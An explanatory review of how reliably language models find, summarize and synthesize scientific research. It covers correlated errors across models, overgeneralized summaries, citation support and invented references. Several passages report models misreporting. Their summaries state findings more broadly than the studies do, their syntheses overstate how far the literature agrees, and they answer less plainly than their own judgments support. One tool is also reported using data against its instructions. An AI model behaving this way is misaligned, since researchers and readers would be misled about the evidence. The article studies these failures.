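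A researcher could use the same kind of prompt to ask for competing explanations of a finding. But in the experiment on states, the probabilities matched frequency in text, so a probability of 10% next to a hypothesis may mean that few people have written about it, not that the evidence is against it. Rewording a request has limits too. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors that avoid clichés or that other models would not choose, the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

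### When the majority is good evidence

Following the majority is often reasonable. Suppose eleven research groups study a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. Now suppose ten of the groups repeat the eleventh's conclusion. All eleven will agree, which looks more convincing, but they will be right only 70% of the time.

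The value of a consensus therefore depends on how independently people reached it. The frequency of a claim in the training text doesn't show this. Eleven independent replications and eleven repetitions of a single study can have much the same effect on a model, unless it has also learned which articles rely on which. The same problem arises when a model's literature review overstates how far the studies agree, as described later.

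*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests the worst case with questions designed to bring out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models learn by imitating people. The large models of that time were much less truthful than people, and the paper predicted that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem. Preference training has since reduced some of these errors, but there is no reason to expect it to correct mistakes that the raters share.

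Liu's study used the same questions to measure diversity. After preference training, repeated answers all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions. Asking such a model the same question again therefore gives little protection against a misconception it has learned, though these figures don't show whether the answers were right.

### Asking several models

Researchers often try to guard against one model's mistakes by asking several models the same question and accepting the majority answer. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

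*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

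A third is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and human test-takers would also tend to pick the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figure, especially for the best models, because two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. These doubts matter less for voting, where one can compare the majority's answer directly with the best model's.

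Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, made that comparison with seven models on 555 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.285, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. To convert this into a number of independent models, they used the formula

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. If N measurements have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of N_eff independent measurements. For the seven models, this gives 7/(1 + 6 × 0.285), or 2.58. Adding more models of the same kind would help very little, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.5 here.

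The most popular answer among the seven models was right on 88.6% of the questions, counting ties as errors, while the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on 95.3%. The vote did worse mainly because the models shared errors. If models with these seven accuracies had made errors independently, at least four of them would have been right on about 97% of the questions, even though the least accurate model scored only 63.2%.

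For 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven models was right. Nee and colleagues raised accuracy to 96.2%, slightly above the best model, by giving more weight to models that had done well on other questions in the same subject. This method requires a set of questions with known answers.

These were older models, and multiple-choice questions are simpler than most research questions, but the pattern also appears in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

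Choosing models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it achieves little. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both do so is

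p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For example, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments with one type of truth probe and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. At those correlations, the two models in the example would both accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively. The measured rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. A more accurate second model would usually help more than one from a different company.

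When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Half the claims in the test were false, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. Some of the errors are easy to expose by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But this check can't expose the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be.

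Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement. If three models give different answers, at least two are wrong and the researcher knows to investigate. If they all agree, they may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

### When models contradict the experts

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls toward 1 as n grows, so the number of pairs increases only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs, and most experts believed him.

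In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model showed that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. A model that could only restate the consensus would have produced an attempted proof of the conjecture or a statement that it was probably true.

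*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof and discusses why people had missed it. Thomas Bloom writes that a mathematician would have needed to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős had repeatedly endorsed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's grid to more complicated number systems, and know enough of a specialized branch of number theory to see that such an extension could work. Few people met all of these conditions. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem but never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample and considered the kind of number system that eventually worked, but found it too daunting to pursue.

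By contrast, the model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, according to Arul Shankar. It went through ideas from many areas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It departed from the consensus about the answer but relied mostly on theorems that number theorists had accepted for years. Its broad training helped because few specialists in discrete geometry knew those theorems.

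More than one model could do this. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system that coordinates many AI agents, was later run on the same problem using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the same central approach. However, its developers chose the problem knowing that a solution existed, which OpenAI's researchers had not known.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the mathematicians who studied the proof could have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do that while the conjecture seemed true. A model's time is less scarce, and OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Wood also warns that the result doesn't show how often AI has produced a false proof.

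In October 2026, AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that the proof had been checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In both cases, mathematicians could accept a surprising result from a model without trusting the model, because a valid proof settles the question however many experts expected the opposite.

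The common view can still discourage a model from trying. Willison (2026) reproduced some prompts that Anthropic's researchers used when Claude Mythos found weaknesses in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the encryption standard AES. In one prompt, the researchers complained that models often made no attempt because they assumed the problem was "impossible to solve". The researchers had to insist several times that they wanted new attacks and not an easier target.

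Most disputes in medicine or the social sciences have no equivalent of a proof. If a model recommended the 60 mg dose that only 10% of the articles support, a researcher would have to examine the trials to tell whether the model had noticed something most authors had missed or had made a mistake.

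## How accurately models summarize a single study

Models often overgeneralize when they summarize a single study, stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. They do this even though summarizing should be one of their easier tasks, since the article is in the prompt and they don't need to recall it. Every number in such a summary can be correct, so a researcher using it to judge a trial behind a recommendation will miss the problem if they check only for invented facts.

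### Three signs of overgeneralization

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three changes in wording. The table illustrates each with an invented trial in which 240 adults aged 60 to 75 with insomnia used either a bright or a dim evening lamp for eight weeks.

| Change | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped quantifier | "Of the participants who used the bright lamp, 58% reported better sleep." | "Older adults with insomnia sleep better with light therapy." |
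| Past tense turned into present | "Light therapy shortened the time participants took to fall asleep." | "Light therapy shortens the time people take to fall asleep." |
| Description turned into recommendation | "The results may be relevant to the care of older adults." | "Doctors should consider light therapy for older adults with insomnia." |

The claim that older adults sleep better is a generic, a statement about a whole category with no number or word such as "some" or "most". It could mean nearly all older adults with insomnia or just many of them. Reporting a result in the present tense instead of the past suggests that it holds beyond the people in the trial. Recommending the treatment also assumes that its benefit outweighs its cost and side effects, which the trial may not have examined.

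Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as having a "generalized conclusion" if it contained at least one generalized claim. They compared each summary with its source and did not judge whether the broader claim was true, so a summary that switches to the present tense counts as overgeneralizing even if twenty other trials support the broader claim.

### The test of ten models

The study used 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals and 100 from multidisciplinary and psychology journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Ten models produced 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, though the newer models summarized only the medical ones. Three of the models also wrote 600 summaries of full-length medical articles. Some prompts only asked for a summary, while others told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, or not to introduce any inaccuracies.

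The table shows what percentage of summaries of the medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
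| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

The paper's best-known figures, overgeneralization in 26% to 73% of cases for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are percentage-point increases over the abstracts, which overgeneralized in 20% of cases. DeepSeek, for example, overgeneralized in 46% of cases, 26 points more than the abstracts.

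The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did best, with summaries that did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But they are not sharply separated from the other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was only one point below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee list among the six models that did overgeneralize. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 is also above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they set to allow for multiple tests.

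Across the models, asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test that explanation. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the odds by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7, but many chat interfaces don't let the user change this setting.

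The study compared the models' summaries of the 100 full-length articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, the shares differ by less. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little more than twice the share. The ratio also varied widely between models. Calculated from the published coefficients, it was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when accessed through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

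Newer models mostly did worse than older ones. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models pick up broad claims from their training text. Peters adds that people who rate responses during later training may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Peters's explanation would fit the effects of preference training described earlier, but the study did not compare models before and after that training.

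### Error or normal compression?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but doubts that they show errors. Grawitch argues that an abstract is among the most compressed and cautious parts of an article, and that authors routinely generalize much further in their discussion sections. People read summaries to find out what a study means, so summarizing involves some interpretation. On this view, the study measured how closely models keep to a text but could not distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

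The coding details partly support the objection. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for four older models, the number of summaries that newly counted as generalized equals the number that moved from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. The main count for these models is therefore in effect a count of tense changes. Models added recommendations in no more than 5% of summaries. In one published example, a trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain type of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, a change that would mislead few cardiologists.

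Other summaries are harder to defend. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the duration, and adds a safety claim that is not in the quoted conclusion.

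Compression alone does not explain the broadening either. The summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were also short, yet they did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they stated the findings. Grawitch replies that summaries for clinicians are a narrow genre. They are, but a researcher deciding whether to cite a trial needs a summary much more like those than like a newspaper story.

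Tense has a modest effect on how widely readers think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 one-sentence findings to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Every finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same task 50 times each. Across all groups, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered it by 0.30.

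Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. An expert may therefore have more reservations than a student about a generic in a summary. Peters and colleagues caution that the models' ratings reflect learned associations, not beliefs.

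They also asked how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. The unqualified statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" was chosen by 6% of the people and in 52% of ChatGPT-5's answers. Most of the people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", which was also DeepSeek's most common answer.

This result supports both sides. Hardly anyone wanted the bare generic that ChatGPT-5 favored. But most people preferred a present-tense wording, and the 2025 study counted such sentences, including the one about coffee, as generalized. That study's rates therefore probably overstate how many summaries would mislead an expert. Leaving out a dose, a comparison or a population is more serious, because even an expert cannot recover it from the summary.

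### Exaggeration in the source

A faithful summary will still overclaim if the article does. Of the 100 abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee took from multidisciplinary and psychology journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion, so models had little room to broaden those conclusions.

Causal language is a clearer measure of exaggeration than tense, because some study designs can't support causal claims. A cross-sectional study records everything at a single point in time. If people who use social media more are also more anxious, such a study can't show whether social media use causes anxiety, anxiety causes social media use, or something else causes both. Calvin Isch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used a classifier to examine 194,631 social science articles that relied only on cross-sectional data, in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Silicon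 Canals reported that 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The share was close to 20% from 1980 to 2000 and exceeded 60% by 2024. It was higher in journals ranked above the median (54.4%) than in those below it (43.3%).

Medical authors do something similar. In *Causal and associational language in observational health research*, reviewers judged that about 52% of abstracts from 18 prominent journals moderately or strongly implied that an exposure caused an outcome. The articles date from 2010 to 2019, so language models did not influence their wording.

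Models may also be making the source papers themselves less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed the same. One would expect this pattern if authors were polishing their drafts with models that removed qualifications, but the comparison cannot rule out other causes.

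A careful reader can discount some of this exaggeration. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested whether models do the same, using cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, meaning they presented the results more favorably than the data warranted. The spin influenced the models' interpretation of the results more than that of clinicians and medical researchers. The models could detect spin accurately when asked to, but still passed it on in plain-language summaries.

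### Newer models and requests for caution

The newest models in Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study date from early that year, and developers have released several generations since. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that these models did not reliably produce the same generalizations. But the test was informal and used only one article, the 2025 study itself.

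Isch and colleagues ran larger tests, but they measured causal claims, not tense or generics. In one test, 887 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree each read a version of one of 28 real abstracts and summarized the study in their own words. The researchers gave the same material to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The table shows how many summaries made causal claims, as reported by Silicon Canals.

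| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, with a note that the design cannot establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and comments on the problems of interpretation | 59.4% | 30.3% |

The rewritten abstracts made no causal claims, but GPT-4.1 still made them in nearly nine out of ten summaries, and half of the people did too. Isch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank people and the model, because the two experiments address different questions. The results for each can still be compared with and without the note about the study's design. The note cut GPT-4.1's causal claims by more than half, but its effect on people's summaries was not statistically significant.

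In a follow-up, five models summarized 100 articles with each of four prompts. They included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both newer than any model in the 2025 study. When the prompt asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the findings' real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When it asked for caution, causal language decreased in every model except GPT-4.1, and averaged 5.0% across the five. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* reports that some prompts even produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, which summarizes the same group's research, adds that models' summaries can shift with the user's beliefs, a problem discussed below.

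Asking for caution helped when asking for accuracy had backfired, possibly because a request for caution bears directly on how strongly to state a claim. A model told "do not introduce any inaccuracies" could still write "Light therapy shortens the time people take to fall asleep", because it could treat that sentence as accurate. But the two studies also used different models and counted different things, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

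Some comparisons with human summaries are more favorable to the models. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five open models write very short summaries of 35,621 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. On average, between 33% and 40% of the words in each model's summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% in summaries by researchers. Staying close to the source's wording leaves less room for distortion, but changing even one word, such as "was" to "is", can still give a finding the wrong scope.

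*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that the most recent models also tend to overstate what individual papers establish. Zyskind asked six leading models whether earlier work had already studied research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 such questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six models had gaps of at least 30 percentage points between their judgments and their answers. The models recognized most of their overstatements of related papers when asked to check the full texts separately. When Zyskind built the answers from Astra's judgments and these checks, the share that plainly said the question was unstudied rose to 95%.

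As with spin, the models could detect the problem but did not use that ability when writing the answer. In Zyskind's comparison of 22 models, the more capable models judged more accurately, but they also had larger gaps between their judgments and what they reported. A more capable model may therefore be more useful for checking a summary but not write a more careful one without being asked to.

### When the model sees only the abstract

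Many articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have only the abstract to work from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined whether this could make the model's answers too confident. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, read 14,149 articles from eight journals. It identified each article's main result and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in all three sections.

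This counts against Grawitch's assumption that abstracts are the cautious part of an article, at least for the main result. In the discussion, authors may still speculate more widely about what that result means. The ratings also come from one model and one publisher, and Thelwall did not test any summaries. The study identifies a way a model could become overconfident, but doesn't show that this happens.

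Isch and colleagues compared summaries made from abstracts with summaries made from full texts and found no evidence of a difference in causal language for any of their five models or four prompts. Full texts also contain plenty of overclaiming. Of the 69,580 articles they could examine in full text, 81.8% included at least one causal passage. Among 25 articles whose abstracts were purely descriptive, 11 made a matching causal claim somewhere in the text. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested also broadened claims when given the whole article.

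Access to the full text may affect what a summary can include more than how strongly it words the main finding. If the lamp trial paper mentions only in its discussion that a third of the participants stopped using the lamp, a model that has read only the abstract can't report this, even when prompted to be cautious.

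## How well models find, read and synthesize a literature

A researcher reviewing a literature has to find the relevant studies, read each one correctly and judge what they show together. Most tests of language models cover only part of this work. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues tested all of it in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), using a set of articles that experts had already reviewed. Their results let us distinguish failures of access, reading and judgment. Only some of these failures follow from training a model to predict plausible text.

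The articles all mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025, Schultz and two other researchers searched databases and journals for that exact phrase and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. They classified 84 as mentioning the plume only in passing and 18 as discussing it substantially. Four of the 18 were specifically about it.

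Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July and August 2026, using each company's entry-level paid plan. These plans limit how much a tool can search, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Each tool did each task only once, so small differences between tools may be due to chance.

### Finding the articles

Researchers gave five tools the same request to find peer-reviewed articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume". Three were online assistants in their "deep research" modes, which run many web searches before writing a report. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can operate a browser. The researchers later reran the two agents after logging in to a university library.

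| Tool | Found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web interface) | 7 | – |

Before the login, the five tools together found 57 articles. Gemini's figure may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16 of them. Every article the other four tools reported was among the 102. No tool found more than 12 of the 18 substantial articles, so a researcher who relied on one tool would have missed at least a third of them and could not have known this from its list.

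The agents used the same models and the same prompt before and after the login, so lack of access explains most of what they missed the first time. But the login both opened subscription journals and let the agents past websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate these effects. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, yet without the login Claude Code found none of the 11 in the set because the society's website blocked its automated requests. The site didn't block Codex, which found eight.

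Search results also depend on what the engine indexes. Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar covers full texts and returned 183. The journal *Weather* published about a third of the 102 articles. Its publisher provides the 11 from before about 2005 as scanned images, which a text search can't match, and the tools found only two of them.

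As a result, the searches favored recent work. Together, the five tools missed only 22% of the articles that appeared in 2020 or later, but 52% of the articles from 1995 to 2019. Library access removed this imbalance for Codex but not for Claude Code, which found 39% of the articles from before 2000 and 93% of those from 2020 onward.

Next-token prediction does not explain failures to access articles. A model that tracked truth perfectly would still miss an article if a website blocked its access. The task was also easier to define than most literature searches, since an article either contains the phrase or doesn't. To find all the trials relevant to a treatment, a tool would also have to judge relevance.

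### Reading the articles

For the next task, the researchers removed the access problem by giving PDFs of all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool had to build a database with one row per article, recording the plume's role in it, what the authors meant by the term, and a supporting quotation with its page number.

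All three tools recognized the 18 substantial articles, but they also classified many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Codex misclassified 66 of them (79%), NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Claude Code 34 (40%).

The study measured agreement with the experts' classification by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Claude Code agreed with the experts on 68 of the 102 articles, so p_o is 0.67. With p_e at 0.49, κ is 0.34. κ is 0.09 for both Codex and NotebookLM, hardly better than chance. The experts' classification serves as the correct answer here, although whether a concept is integral to an article is partly a matter of opinion.

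The tools erred in opposite directions on at least one question. The experts recorded that seven articles describe a prefrontal trough, a weather feature that can form ahead of a cold front. NotebookLM reported that 39 articles describe one, but was correct about only six of them. Codex correctly identified one article and missed the other six.

The tools were much better at copying text than at interpreting it. A script checked every quotation against the PDFs. Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and on the page it named. Claude Code's 101 quotations were also accurate, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM supplied 101 as well, but altered the wording of seven without marking the change. It gave the wrong page for 52 of the 94 it quoted exactly.

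We would expect a system that writes by predicting each word to alter some quotations, since a likely word can replace the original. The misclassified articles are harder to explain. The request was to describe the role the plume played in each article, and describing some role may be a more natural reply than "almost none", though the study did not test this. A researcher who checked only the quotations from Codex would have found no errors, even though Codex had misclassified most of the articles.

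### Judging what the articles show together

The same three tools then each wrote a critical synthesis of the 102 articles, organized around ten themes. The prompt required a source and page for every claim and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. Two experts scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the 2025 review, while Reviewer B had not worked on it. The table shows their average scores for veracity and insight, two of the five criteria.

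| Tool | Veracity, A | Insight, A | Veracity, B | Insight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Al Kalbani and colleagues conclude that the syntheses were largely accurate but offered little insight. Reviewer B's scores clearly support this, but Reviewer A's support it less well because A scored Claude Code almost the same for insight as for veracity. The two reviewers gave identical scores only 24% of the time and ranked the tools differently.

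The prompt may also have limited the tools' performance. As the researchers acknowledge, its rules penalized unsupported statements but didn't reward interpretation, so the safest response was to repeat the articles' content. The prompt also named several problems raised in the 2025 review. The test therefore can't show how insightful the tools would be with more freedom, or whether they would have noticed those problems on their own.

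The specific errors the reviewers found are better evidence of the tools' poor judgment than the scores are. When asked where the literature agreed, all three tools overstated the agreement. NotebookLM reported "absolute consensus", although its prompt prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated one. The earlier reading errors suggest a possible cause. If a tool mistakes a passing mention of a claim for a discussion of it, it will count articles that merely repeat the claim as evidence for it.

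One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer, but the original 1968 definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the 102 articles make the same mistake, so a researcher who checked the sentence against those articles would have found support for it. This error fits the account of models as predictors of plausible text better than any other in the study, because the false description is common in the literature. But people made the mistake first, and one purpose of the 2025 review was to correct such confusion.

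Other errors also sounded plausible. One synthesis abbreviated "capping inversion" as CIN, which meteorologists use for "convective inhibition". NotebookLM attributed a quotation to an article that does not contain it. The quotation comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

The tools that cited more of the substantial articles also cited more of the others. Of the 102 articles, Claude Code cited 79, including all 18 substantial ones. NotebookLM cited 41, including 16 substantial ones, and Codex cited 27, including 13 substantial ones.

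The tools did better than one might expect at proposing future research. NotebookLM only repeated gaps stated in the articles, but Codex and Claude Code also inferred some from what the articles lacked. For example, Codex proposed tracing the origin of the air across many events and studying plumes that produced no storms. The 2025 review had made similar recommendations. This is some evidence that a model can do more than restate its sources, but the review had been public for more than a year and could have been in the models' training text.

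### Whether cited sources support the claims

The study checked quotations systematically, but not whether every cited article supported the sentence citing it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that even a source that supports a claim may not be good enough evidence for the decision at hand.

In a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues measured how well the sources that language models cite support the models' medical claims. As Al Kalbani and colleagues report, between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their cited sources. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. Judging whole responses is much stricter than judging statements, because one unsupported statement makes a whole response fail.

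In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested newer models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They used another language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. For the 11 leading commercial models they tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

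More searching lowered the share of claims that passed the check. With a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of GPT-5.4's claims passed. With a limit of 150, 17% did. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine, but they did not test this directly.

Their method may understate how many claims had support. A claim counted as unsupported if the judge was uncertain about it, and a citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it. The researchers calibrated the judge against only 50 to 100 human-reviewed judgments. These choices make the percentages less reliable as absolute rates, but they do not easily explain why support fell so far as the same models searched more.

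A citation can also be correct even though the model did not use the source. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and then adds a reference to a supplied document that happens to say so. The document supports the answer but played no part in producing it. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They asked each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied some of the activations from one run into the other and measured the effect:

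score = (D_copied − D_irrelevant)/(D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

D is the model's raw score for an opening citation bracket as the next token, minus its score for a period. For example, D might be 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises D to 1, the result is 0.5, because the copying restored half of the difference.

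The question was worded identically in both runs, yet the activations for the word "Uganda" in it had a strong effect. They seemed to carry a signal that the same name had appeared in the document, and copying them between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer had a weaker effect. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that name matching largely determines whether the model cites.

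Matching names works well for a document about Uganda's capital. It would work badly for an article that mentions a drug without testing it, and the Spanish-plume tools made a similar mistake when they treated a mention of a topic as a discussion of it. But van Dort and Heuss studied one small model on simple questions and did not trace how it produced its answers, so their results do not show that the model ignored the documents or that larger models cite the same way. When they gave the model harder questions that each required several documents, it cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time.

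Some developers have built retrieval systems specifically for scientific literature. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes one that synthesizes the papers it retrieves, and *Nature* published a version of the work in February 2026. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested only general-purpose tools, so their results may not apply to specialized systems.

### Invented references in published papers

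Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches they scored or in the three syntheses. They found one in a NotebookLM search, which they had excluded because the tool used the 2025 review's public data against instructions. The invented article's reference had an identifier from an unrelated paper.

Published papers contain many more. In July 2026, the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the aging brain whose authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese report on the case, states that most of the articles listed in the commentary do not appear in public databases. A PubMed identifier is a number that gives no hint of an article's title or authors. A model that doesn't look it up has to supply a likely title and likely authors, as it supplies a likely date for an unknown birthday. Unlike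 the failures of access, this error follows directly from predicting plausible text, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

Two large audits have tried to count such references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. They found at least one invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told an interviewer, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he began the project after a chatbot added an invented reference to one of his manuscripts. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor caught it.

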